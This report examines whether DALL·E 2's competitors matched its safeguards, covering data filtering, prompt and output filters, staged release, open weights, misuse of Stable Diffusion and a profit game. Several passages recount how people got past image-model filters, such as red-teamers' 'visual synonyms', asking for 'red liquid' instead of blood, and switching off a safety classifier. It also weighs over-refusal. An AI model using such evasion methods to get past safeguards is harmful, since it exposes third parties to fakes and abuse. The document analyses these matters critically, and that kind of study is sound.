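# Do competitors match a cautious lab's safeguards when they release comparable image generators?

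## What safeguards did DALL·E 2 have, and what would it mean to match them?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, such as "a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square", into a picture within seconds. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, showed its first one, DALL·E, in early 2021. Its images were cartoonish and often had plain backgrounds (Fortune, 2022). DALL·E 2, which came out on 6 April 2022, could produce images close to photographs. In the comparison on OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, evaluators preferred its images to the first version's for photorealism 88.8% of the time.

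DALL·E 2 needed safeguards because its images were realistic. People can use a convincing fake photograph to humiliate someone, swindle them or spread a false story about a war. OpenAI released the model with a risk document of the kind developers now call a system card, which describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The company warned in it that without enough guardrails, people could use such models for "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces the passage. Because of these risks, OpenAI gave very few people access and put checks on what they did.

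Within five months other companies offered comparable generators, including Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download for free. The question of whether they took comparable care has come up again with later generators, so this report uses three terms with fixed meanings. The leader is the company whose image generator sets the standard that others copy. A follower is a company that releases a comparable generator afterwards. Safeguards are everything a developer does to stop a generator making or spreading harmful images, from choosing training data to closing accounts.

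### How the generator works and where it runs

Developers train text-to-image models on captioned pictures, roughly 650 million of them for DALL·E 2, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field. In *Surreal or too real?*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, DALL·E's product manager, Joanne Jang, compared this to showing a child hundreds of millions of flash cards. After enough pictures labelled "yoga", she said, the child works out that yoga involves certain poses and a mat.

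The drawing itself takes two steps, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, set out for other researchers. They started from CLIP, an earlier model that turns any caption or picture into a list of numbers, in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. Given a caption *y*, a first network (the prior) produces *z*, the list that a picture with this caption would plausibly have. A second network (the decoder) draws a picture *x* from *z*. As a formula:

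P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The probability of getting a certain picture for a caption is the probability that the prior produces that picture's list, times the probability that the decoder produces the picture from that list. The decoder is a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, leaving a picture that fits the list. Two more networks then enlarge the result from 64 by 64 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. The system could also edit existing pictures, so a user could upload a photograph and describe a change to it.

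This process includes no rule about what the picture may show, so a developer who wants limits has to change the training pictures or build checks around the networks.

Where the model runs also matters. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has them can generate pictures. DALL·E 2 was a hosted model, meaning that OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers and users sent requests over the internet. OpenAI could therefore read each request, inspect each result, close accounts and tighten a filter from one day to the next. It could also switch the model off, and its developer page now lists DALL·E 2 as shut down. A company that publishes the weights instead (open weights) loses these controls, because anyone can run or alter the model on their own machine and nobody can recall the copies. Of the safeguards OpenAI used in 2022, only the cleaning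 of the training data has an effect that stays in the weights, and the rest depend on hosting.

### The layers, from the training data to the waiting list

OpenAI's earliest safeguard for DALL·E 2 was to filter the training data. In a post on its work before training, OpenAI described building classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to find graphic violence and sexual content among hundreds of millions of captioned images, and then deleting what they caught. Staff started with a few hundred examples of each kind, ran the classifier, had people label the pictures that were hard to classify or that it got wrong, and trained it again. They set it to err on the side of deleting, which removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of that 5% broke no rule. OpenAI's reason was that teaching a model more things later is much easier than making it forget something.

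OpenAI trained two copies of its older image generator GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the cleaned data. The copy trained on cleaned data generally produced less explicit material when testers asked for it, but it also drew fewer women. For the request "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women, and the second drew men almost exclusively. The filters had also cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that its dataset showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

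OpenAI corrected this by weighting the pictures that remained. In its illustration, half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats are now two thirds of what is left, and counting each remaining dog picture twice in training restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether a picture came from the full or the filtered collection, and gave each picture the weight P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture). A picture with a 0.8 probability of coming from the full collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, both "man" and "woman" returned to within about 1% of their original frequency. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that OpenAI nonetheless loosened the filters for the next version, partly because they removed too many images of women.

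In a second round of deletion, OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the training data because its internal predecessors to DALL·E 2 had sometimes reproduced a training picture outright. In a test with 50,000 prompts, staff found a few hundred such copies. After they removed almost a quarter of the data as duplicates, they found none.

A prompt filter then checked the user's written request or uploaded photo and could block it before any image was generated. By July 2022, the content policy behind the filter banned violent, pornographic, hateful and political images. NPR's reporter found that the ban on political images extended to ballot boxes and protests. Users who requested a banned image received no picture and were warned that repeated attempts could lead to suspension.

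Filters of this kind work on words, so users can get around them by rewording their prompts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers used "visual synonyms" to get past the defences against sexual content before the launch. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release, which closed some gaps but not others. In July, NPR's reporter showed that a user who was not allowed to ask for blood could still ask for "red liquid".

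In July, OpenAI also began adjusting some of the requests it allowed. When a user described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system drew a more varied set of people. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company did not say how this worked, but outside researchers noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts.

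DALL·E 2 had specific safeguards for images of real people. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the service rejected uploads with realistic faces and attempts to produce the likeness of celebrities or politicians. The company also used "advanced techniques", which it did not describe, against photorealistic faces of real individuals. In the spring, OpenAI had relied partly on users' cooperation, asking early users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces in them (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). Together with the ban on sexual content, these limits guarded against non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later let users upload faces again, once it trusted its filters more.

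The next layer was an output classifier, software that checks the finished image and withholds it if it breaks the rules. There is little public evidence about this layer in DALL·E 2. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who wrote a critique of the launch later that year, include the filtering of finished images in their list of ten safeguards. In July, OpenAI mentioned more accurate filters for blocking images but didn't explain how they worked. OpenAI gives more detail about its newer generators. Its 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks on the text before generation, on uploaded images, and on the result before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), that model's successor builds on the same foundations.

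An output classifier can catch requests that were reworded to get past the prompt filter, because the rewording leaves the picture as bad as before. Hypothetically, if the prompt filter misses one bad request in ten and the output classifier misses one bad picture in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, provided that they fail independently. That condition doesn't hold when a user asks for "red liquid" instead of blood, because the phrase gets past the prompt filter and the output classifier can hardly tell the two apart in a picture.

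OpenAI's staff could also review the images DALL·E 2 produced. In April the company limited access to about 400 users. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, it said this kept the number of images low enough for people to review. The number cannot have stayed that low for long, because by 18 May users had made over 3 million images, an average of some 70,000 a day since the launch. By then an automated system was flagging suspicious images for reviewers.

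Jang reported that the system had flagged under 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations, which led OpenAI to deactivate the accounts. Even if users had downloaded all 3 million images, that would be fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations. These low numbers are somewhat reassuring, but they include only what the system caught, and OpenAI had picked the first users.

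Choosing the 400 initial users was itself a safeguard, and perhaps the strongest one. Staged release means giving access to a small group first and widening it as the developer finds and fixes problems. In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" the model, meaning to attack it to find its weaknesses. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to open the model only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. Analytics India Magazine broke the 400 down into 200 employees, 165 "company friends" (board members, some Microsoft staff, and friends and family of employees), ten creatives and a few researchers. Nobody could use the images commercially.

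From 18 May, OpenAI admitted up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. On 20 July it announced that it would invite a million people over the coming weeks, started selling credits for extra images and granted commercial rights. The earlier rate would have admitted at most 9,000 people in nine weeks, so the July step was on the order of a hundred times larger. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that with a million new users, deeply troubling examples were a matter of time.

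Casper and colleagues thought DALL·E 2's layered safeguards had been very successful, and knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive content out of it. Their evidence was Reddit posts by people who had tried prompts like "transparent swimsuit" and failed, often losing their accounts. These anecdotes are no substitute for a systematic test, but Casper and colleagues were critics and had good reason to report any failure they found.

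### What OpenAI expected to happen next

In a risk document quoted by Vox, OpenAI acknowledged that even if the preview did no direct harm, showing what the technology could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers inside the company were keen to release "because they were seeing that others were catching up".

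These two remarks matter for how much a cautious leader can achieve. If rivals were already close in April 2022, comparable generators were coming anyway, and OpenAI's care could shape only its own product and perhaps the habits of the field. If the launch itself drew in money and people, OpenAI bears some responsibility for followers whose safeguards it could not control. Both are probably true. Google had a comparable generator and declined to release it, as Farid wrote in Discover's *Text-To-Image AI*, so OpenAI had a close rival. Casper and colleagues report that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, named DALL·E 2 as a principal inspiration. They concede that image generators for offensive content were probably inevitable, but they object to the timing because a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time.

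They also fault the risk document for including almost nothing on copycats. That is slightly unfair, because the sentence Vox quoted shows that OpenAI had seen the problem. But seeing it changed little about what the company did. OpenAI withheld the weights but published a paper on the method, and it had shown investors that such a model could be built. Brundage defended releasing anything at all by arguing that developers cannot predict much of what goes wrong until people use a model. That is a fair argument for a preview with 400 users, but it has little bearing on what competitors learn from the preview.

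### Three things that "matching" can mean

A competitor can match a cautious lab's written rules, working safeguards or measured results, and matching one does not guarantee matching the others.

Written rules are the content policy, which tells users what they may not make. A competitor can copy a content policy quickly. It can also copy launch practices such as outside red-teaming, a waiting list or a published system card. Such a practice becomes a release norm when companies come to expect it of one another, whether or not a law requires it. One norm that had already caught on by 2022, according to Vox, was publishing a "model card" that documents a model's risks.

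Working safeguards include the cleaned data, the filters, the classifier, the reviewers and the closed accounts, all of which require money and staff. Outsiders can test some of them by typing a forbidden request, but can hardly see others at all. Academic researchers criticised OpenAI for keeping its training data secret, because outsiders could not tell what was producing the stereotypes in its pictures. Because of the same secrecy, a competitor cannot know exactly what it would have to match.

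Measured results are what the generator does when testers send it requests. The basic measure is the refusal rate, the share of test requests it declines. Testers also need to measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests, because a small gain in safety can come with a larger rise in over-refusal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), on the image generator built into ChatGPT, gives one score for keeping output safe and another for not refusing harmless requests, both with a maximum of 1. With the image safeguards alone, the scores were 0.955 and 0.941. When the chat model could also refuse, the safety score rose to 0.971 and the score for harmless requests fell to 0.856.

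An invented example shows how much the three senses of matching can differ. Companies A and B both forbid sexual images of real people, in identical words, and both have a prompt filter. Company A trained its filter on thousands of rewordings and also runs a classifier on the output. Company B's filter searches for words on a banned list, and the company has no further check after it. A tester sends each company the same 200 requests, of which 100 break the rule and 100 are harmless.

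| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | No sexual images of real people | No sexual images of real people |
| Prompt filter | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-breaking requests refused | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Company B blocks the 40 users who made the request bluntly but serves the 60 who worded it differently. It also blocks harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a roast chicken breast. Company B could still truthfully say in a press release that it has the same policy as Company A and a filter to enforce it. The two companies would score the same in a comparison of published rules or on a checklist with a line for "prompt filter".

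Conversely, a third company might have no effective prompt filter and still match Company A's results, because it cleaned its training data so thoroughly that the model draws nudity badly or not at all. Someone who checked only whether it had copied Company A's safeguards would unfairly rate it lower. Measured results are the most important sense of matching because they are what victims of fake images care about, but they are also the hardest to establish. Testers have to send the same requests to both generators at about the same time and agree on which requests are harmful.

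In 2022 hardly anyone could have done this. Vox quoted a paper in which researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, complained that the field had no shared standards and little shared knowledge of what a safe deployment looks like. The best public figure for DALL·E 2, the 0.05% of downloaded or shared images that OpenAI flagged, is no use for comparison because it depends on who the users were and how sensitive OpenAI's detector was. A competitor with a less sensitive detector would report a lower number, which would look better.

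### Where a refused user goes

If the leader's safeguards are excellent but one follower's are poor, a user whom the leader refuses can take the same request to the follower. The public's exposure then depends less on the average generator than on the least strict one that is easy to get and good enough for the purpose. Casper and colleagues write that "the weakest access link determines how accessible a given AI technology system is". They were referring to the published details of DALL·E 2's training, which they thought undid the care OpenAI had put into its filters. The same rule applies just as well to a market with several sellers.

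A lax image generator begins to undercut a strict one when its pictures get close in quality, so a comparable follower matters more than a crude one. In July 2022, a person whom DALL·E 2 had refused could turn to DALL·E mini, a free imitation unaffiliated with OpenAI and recently renamed Craiyon. But NPR's reporter found its pictures far less impressive, and nobody would have taken them for photographs, so it was a poor substitute for someone who wanted to fake a photograph of a classmate.

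The leader's safeguards still have some value after a careless rival appears, contrary to a strict reading of the weakest-link rule, because switching generators takes effort. The user has to know that the other generator exists, and may have to pay, install software or own a suitable computer. Some people who would type a cruel request into a website they already have open will not go to that trouble. Casper and colleagues accept this when they argue that limits people can get around with effort may still hinder abuse by adding friction. A hosted service adds a further deterrent, because OpenAI made users sign up with an email address and explain why they wanted access, and it monitored what they did. People who run a model on their own computer leave the developer no such record.

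This friction can shrink quickly, however. Farid told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that his team needed about an hour to get Stable Diffusion running. His team are experts, so an hour is a low estimate for a layman. But Casper and colleagues describe how, soon after the model's release, people could use it without writing any code and could adapt it to a particular person with as few as three to five pictures. Older methods of faking required much more material, time or skill. With each such convenience, some people who would not have bothered now might, and these are the people whom a leader's refusal had deterred.

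Most people who leave a strict generator presumably do not intend harm. One reader who responded to Casper and colleagues pointed to amateur artists who choose free tools because they cannot afford paid ones or want to customise them. Over-refusal gives these artists another reason to leave. Their leaving does no harm in itself, but it gives the less strict company more customers and therefore a reason not to become stricter.

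## Did the first competitors match DALL·E 2's safeguards?

Of the three companies that had shown image generators comparable to DALL·E 2 by the end of August 2022, only Google was as cautious as OpenAI. It kept its model, Imagen, inside the company. Midjourney, a small firm in San Francisco, let the public use its generator under looser rules than OpenAI's. Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a safety check that any user could switch off.

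### Google kept Imagen to itself

Google's researchers described Imagen in May 2022, about six weeks after DALL·E 2 came out. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, although Imagen did better than DALL·E 2 in Google's own tests. Both are diffusion models, but Imagen reads the caption with a large language model trained only on text. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports an FID of 7.27 for Imagen and 10.39 for DALL·E 2. FID is a standard measure of how far a model's pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Human raters who saw both models' pictures for a set of 200 prompts also preferred Imagen's.

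Saharia and colleagues feared that people would use a model like Imagen for harassment and misinformation, and they were at least as worried about its training data. Nearly half of Imagen's roughly 860 million captioned pictures came from LAION-400M, which the German non-profit LAION had gathered from the web. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in it. Google had filtered part of its data, but the researchers still judged Imagen "not suitable for public use at this time". In their small tests, it tended to draw people with lighter skin and to fit professions to Western gender stereotypes.

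They also admitted that Imagen was bad at depicting people. When raters had to pick the more realistic of two pictures, one real and one by Imagen, they chose Imagen's about 39% of the time, and about 44% when pictures of people were left out. A company with a reputation to protect might have held back such a model for that reason alone. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, writing in the Taipei Times (2022), thought that big companies were secretive about AI as much to protect intellectual property as to protect the public.

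Google was much less secretive about the method. The Imagen paper gives the design, the size of each network, the data sources and the number of training steps. When Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion three months later, it listed Imagen and DALL·E 2 among the work it had drawn on. Although Google had withheld the product completely, some of what it learned still reached a less careful competitor. In the paper, Saharia and colleagues had also urged other developers not to put such models into public tools without close attention to the training data. Midjourney opened to the public less than two months after the paper appeared.

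### Midjourney opened a hosted service with its own rules

According to Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, Midjourney gave a private demonstration in September 2021 and had a version running on the chat platform Discord by February 2022. Both came before OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, so Midjourney was not strictly a copy. It entered open beta, with no waiting list, on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its invitations to a million people. Users typed requests to a bot on Discord and the model ran on Midjourney's side, so the company could filter requests and ban people as OpenAI did.

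Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Verge in August 2022 that the tool was ill-suited to deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people) and that it banned "photorealistic ultragore", according to Mind Matters' *What Can AI Text-to-Image Generators Do for Artists?* (2022). Midjourney's written rules have since become much longer. The 2026 *Community Guidelines* forbid nudity, gore, sexualised images of real people, disinformation and pictures for political campaigns. The company blocks some text and uploads automatically, and moderators can warn, temporarily suspend or ban users.

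The clearest difference from OpenAI was over famous people. DALL·E 2 rejected attempts to depict celebrities and politicians, while Midjourney allowed them in August 2022, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). Midjourney later made exceptions. For PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023), reporters asked for a photorealistic portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters and got one. When they put Xi's name in the same request, a notice told them that the phrase was banned and that they might lose access if they got around the filter. Midjourney was using the same kind of prompt filter as OpenAI, with a similar threat, to enforce a much narrower rule. Its founder, David Holz, justified the ban by saying that political satire is taboo in China and that trolling the country "doesn't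 help anyone".

In 2022 Midjourney's laxer rule on real people did limited damage, because its pictures didn't look like photographs. The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO*, written days after the open beta began, praised its artistic motifs but rated it below DALL·E 2 in consistency and detail, and well below in photorealism. That limit disappeared as the model improved. In 2023 a fake photograph of the Pope in a puffer jacket, made on Midjourney, fooled people around the world. By January 2024 the company had a more realistic version, and the Taipei Times (2024) reported that propagandists were exploiting the tool, although its CEO, David Holz, had once insisted that he disliked fake photos.

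### Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion away

Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, which built on latent diffusion, a design they had developed at Heidelberg University. Stability AI provided a cluster of 4,000 specialised chips and ran the training, which took about a month. The model could make a picture in seconds on a good home graphics card.

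Stability AI began with a staged release of sorts. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a test in which over 10,000 people were making 1.7 million images a day, too many for anyone to review. At that rate, they made more images in two days than the 3 million DALL·E 2's early users had made in six weeks. Stability also offered the weights to researchers on request and had sent them to just over a thousand by mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

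Within days, somebody leaked Stable Diffusion's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. OpenAI's early users couldn't leak DALL·E 2 because they never had the model itself. The staged release that protected DALL·E 2 therefore did little for Stable Diffusion. On 22 August, Stability AI released the weights to everyone, as PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reported.

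The release came with two safeguards, a licence and an output classifier. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says the licence makes ethical and legal use "your responsibility". Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, thought the licence was weak because nobody could penalise users who broke it. The classifier, called the Safety Classifier, was included by default. According to ActuIA, an AI news site, Stability developed it because LAION's earlier collection was known to contain pornographic and racist material. Google had considered the same problem in the same collection and decided not to release anything.

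Stability said its classifier removed outputs "that may not be desired by the model user" and that users could readily adjust it. It protected users from unwelcome images, but it couldn't protect third parties the way a hosted service's classifier does, because anyone who wanted a nude picture of a celebrity could turn it off. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, the MIT critics, add that it didn't work very well even when it was on.

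Stability also ran a hosted version for paying customers, a website called DreamStudio, where it blocked sexual and violent prompts. People who downloaded the model got no comparable filter.

| | DALL·E 2 | Imagen | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion (first release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it in August 2022 | Invited users, up to a million | Nobody outside Google | Anyone, through Discord | Anyone |
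| Where it ran | OpenAI's computers | Google's computers | Midjourney's side | The user's computer, or Stability's website |
| Training data | Sexual and violent images removed | Partly filtered | A "big scrape of the internet" | Selected for attractive pictures |
| Prompt filter | Yes | Not needed | Yes | On the website only |
| Check on finished pictures | Yes | Not needed | Moderators could act | Yes, but users could switch it off |
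| Famous people | Blocked | Not applicable | Mostly allowed | Allowed |
| Banning a user | Possible | Not applicable | Possible | Possible on the website only |

Olson gave Stable Diffusion the kind of request that DALL·E 2 refused. It produced pictures of Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, dancing with a young woman, of Tom Cruise walking through the rubble of Ukraine, and of the Palace of Westminster on fire. Most of the pictures of Johnson and Cruise looked fake, but a few might have convinced a gullible viewer. This was one journalist's trial, and nobody ran a systematic comparison in 2022, but the difference between the two products was clear.

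### Mostaque's reasons and the first misuse

Emad Mostaque, the former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI, made no claim to have matched OpenAI's safeguards and thought its approach was wrong. He told Olson that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control these models, and that he worried more about the public being shut out of AI than about the harm his software could do. The Decoder reported that he called AI enthusiasts' distrust of the public "paternalistic and somewhat condescending".

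He expected openness to turn out well. He estimated that 99% of users had good intentions, and he thought hundreds of thousands of developers could work on countermeasures once the model was public. He argued that fakes would flood the internet whatever he did ("the instability and chaos was coming anyway") and that people would learn to stop trusting pictures. He also had a business to run, and planned to charge for special access and for licences to generate famous characters.

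The 99% is less comforting than it sounds, because if the other 1% made as many pictures per person as everybody else, they would have made 17,000 of the 1.7 million images that the beta testers alone were making each day. The argument about trust also fails for images that do harm without deceiving anyone. Viewers who know that a picture might be fake are harder to deceive about a war, but a woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her is humiliated even if all of them know it is fake.

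Misuse began when the model leaked, before its official release. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) summarises TechCrunch's reporting that 4chan threads filled with AI-made nude pictures of celebrities. Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate", and the AI Incident Database has an entry for the episode. Reddit then closed several forums for AI-made pornography because they broke its rules on non-consensual intimate imagery. The official release made the same weights available to the same people a few days after the leak, so the leak alone doesn't explain the misuse.

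### Stable Diffusion 2.0 cleaned its training data

Barely three months later, in late November 2022, Stability changed course with version 2.0. It had used a filter made by LAION to remove adult content from the training pictures, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The model card that Microsoft hosts for the 2.1 update gives the filter's setting as 0.1, on a scale of how likely a picture is to be unsafe, and calls that conservative. OpenAI had started with the same kind of safeguard, which suits open weights because users can't simply switch it off.

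Mostaque gave child abuse as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", he wrote to users, using internet shorthand for sexual or otherwise explicit material. A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, and someone running it on their own computer faces no prompt filter. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* compared it with Midjourney, which can block requests on its own service and so has less need to clean its data.

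Version 2.0 also made it much harder to get pictures of celebrities or imitations of living artists, such as the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski. This may have been accidental. The first version used OpenAI's CLIP to interpret captions, and Mostaque said that CLIP had learned from many pictures of celebrities and artists, while the LAION-trained replacement had not. Meyer (2022), however, in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability wanted to avoid lawsuits. Either way, version 2.0 came closer to DALL·E 2's limits on famous people without a rule or filter aimed at them.

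Users were furious, and "a step back" and "a regression" were among the milder comments on the model's main Reddit forum, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models with no restrictions. Mostaque answered that users could restore the missing material by training the model further, and that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model that could depict both children and pornography. Artnet News expected third parties to undo the restrictions soon.

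The restrictions had gaps from the start. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on a forum for people learning machine learning, one user found it trivial to produce sexual images with version 2.0. The same user noticed that a widely used software library for running the model no longer included the output classifier, and had to get it from an older version. This is one person's test, but if it is representative, some users of 2.0 had a model trained on cleaner data and no check on the finished images.

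Stability loosened the filter within weeks. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the first setting had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users struggled to get decent pictures of people. "We listened to our users", the company wrote, and version 2.1 used a less aggressive filter that still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. OpenAI also later loosened its filter, which had removed too many images of women. Both companies faced the same trade-off, but Stability's customers could go back to the old model for free.

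Later versions of Stable Diffusion kept some limits. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* commits the company to a licence that forbids unlawful or exploitative use of its most capable models, and describes partnerships with child-protection groups. But *Stable Diffusion*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, found that users could easily remove the protections in the July 2023 version and that the older versions still worked. Stability's later caution therefore applied mostly to people who chose the newer models.

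### Does OpenAI share the responsibility?

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in November 2022 that Stability AI was not solely to blame for Stable Diffusion's misuse. They wrote that knowing something can be done makes copies easier to fund, even if the originator publishes no details, and OpenAI had published many. Stability could build a comparable product, and people could use it, without agreeing to OpenAI's terms of use or applying for access. In their reply to a critic, they concluded that if a system is safe in itself but others copy it and open the copy to all, "then the safety measures were not effective".

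They therefore held OpenAI and Stability AI jointly responsible, along with Hugging Face, the website that distributed the weights. They wanted developers to limit what a model can do and who can use it, and to publish a full account of its harms and benefits, including those that come from copying. They also thought pressure was best applied to originators. Originating is harder than copying, so there are fewer originators, and these companies tend to have more money and talent. They also decide how the technology first spreads. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission could watch a handful of such companies far more easily than thousands of users.

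There is good evidence for the claim about proof of concept. Boris Dayma, the engineer behind the free imitation DALL·E mini, got the idea from OpenAI's first DALL·E in 2021. He told BBC Science Focus (*Dall-E mini*) that he thought it was so cool that he wanted to build something like it, but when he read the paper, he found it too complicated to understand. The demonstration therefore motivated him before he could use the method.

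### How the replies have held up

One commenter on the essay replied that if OpenAI decided not to work on such tools, someone else would. The commenter was right that others would build image generators, and the evidence was available in 2022. Saharia and colleagues described DALL·E 2 as concurrent work, and Google could hardly have conceived, trained and tested Imagen in the six weeks after DALL·E 2's launch. Midjourney was running before that launch. Latent diffusion, the core of Stable Diffusion, was public early enough for Google to test Imagen against it in May.

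OpenAI's share of the responsibility looks larger when one considers CLIP, which it published in 2021, rather than DALL·E 2. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that every publicly available generator of the time relied on CLIP and that the boom of 2022 could not have happened without it. That claim is probably overstated, since LAION had trained a replacement by November 2022 and Imagen never needed CLIP. But withholding CLIP might have delayed competitors by a year or so, and Casper and colleagues wanted such a delay.

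The reply is much weaker on the point that mattered for victims, which is that Stability published the weights of a model that could draw nude celebrities. Google and Midjourney had comparable technology but did not publish their weights. Olson believed that someone else would have done it if Stability hadn't, which can't be disproved. But Stability released an open model with filtered training data three months later, so it presumably could have filtered the data before the August release if it had been willing to wait and accept the complaints.

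This also weakens the case for concentrating on originators. At least four groups reached roughly the same point within a few months of one another, and the one whose release did most to spread misuse was a university team working with a start-up. A regulator who watched only OpenAI and Google would have missed it. Restraint would have been most effective in the decision to release the weights, which Mostaque made in 2022.

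Critics also said that the evidence of harm was thin. They had a point in 2022, when nobody had yet measured the harm from Stable Diffusion. One asked whether the essay was about 100 victims a year. Casper and colleagues answered with a count of about 15,000 deepfakes online, but it dated from 2019, before Stable Diffusion existed. Another commenter had played with the model for a week and found realistic fakes so slow to make that Photoshop was probably easier. Casper and colleagues replied that new tools were quickly changing this, and named DreamBooth, which adapts the model to one person. They were right about the trend, and the harm turned out to be serious. Common Sense Media's review reports that people went on to make child abuse images with Stable Diffusion and sell them.

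The defence of creative use has held up better. Casper and colleagues saw no fundamental social benefit in general image generators apart from entertainment. One commenter asked whether someone in the 1910s should have given up film because it was useful for propaganda, and another suggested that generators could replace slides full of text with pictures that explain things better. People found uses immediately. In *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, an amateur illustrator describes asking a young daughter what a panda should be doing, then having the generator draw it. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing", and programmers had already begun to build on Stable Diffusion. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*, a training-data analysis from the week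 after the release, mentions that a Midjourney test version already incorporated Stable Diffusion.

The benefits were real, but most of them don't depend on weak safeguards, since a guarded generator can also make harmless images. The open release added free use, privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. The fair comparison is between that extra value and the extra abuse, and neither side had figures for it in 2022.

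The last reply was that the law should deal with misuse. One commenter argued that society regulates what people do with gene editing but leaves the research fairly free, and that it could treat image generators the same way by making deepfake pornography a crime. Another observed that people use cameras for sex crimes and nobody restricts cameras. Casper and colleagues partly agreed, and wanted victims to be able to sue without giving their names publicly and to get court orders against the platforms. But they objected that such remedies come after the damage, and that police had been telling victims to "go offline".

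Lawmakers eventually did what the commenter recommended. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. That was almost three years after fake nudes made with Stable Diffusion first appeared on 4chan. The delay is the best evidence for the critics' claim that a slower release would have given lawmakers time to catch up.

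## Why might a competitor choose weaker safeguards?

Emad Mostaque gave Stable Diffusion away partly on principle. Another company might release an unguarded generator because it is profitable, or because it misjudges the harm. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of these situations. The models leave out most of what happens inside a real company, but they make the reasons precise enough to check against what companies do.

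### A game between two companies

Suppose that companies A and B sell comparable image generators in a market worth 100 (say, 100 million dollars a year), and that each gets half if they are equally strict. Safeguards cost a company 10. A company that is looser than its rival takes 15 of the rival's sales, because some customers want forbidden pictures and others are tired of having harmless requests refused. A loose release also carries a penalty, L, which covers fines, lawsuits, lost contracts and bad press. L is an expected value, so a 10% risk of losing 200 counts as 20. All these numbers are invented, and they give the following profits:

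| | B is careful | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 25, B gets 65 − L |
| A is loose | A gets 65 − L, B gets 25 | A gets 50 − L, B gets 50 − L |

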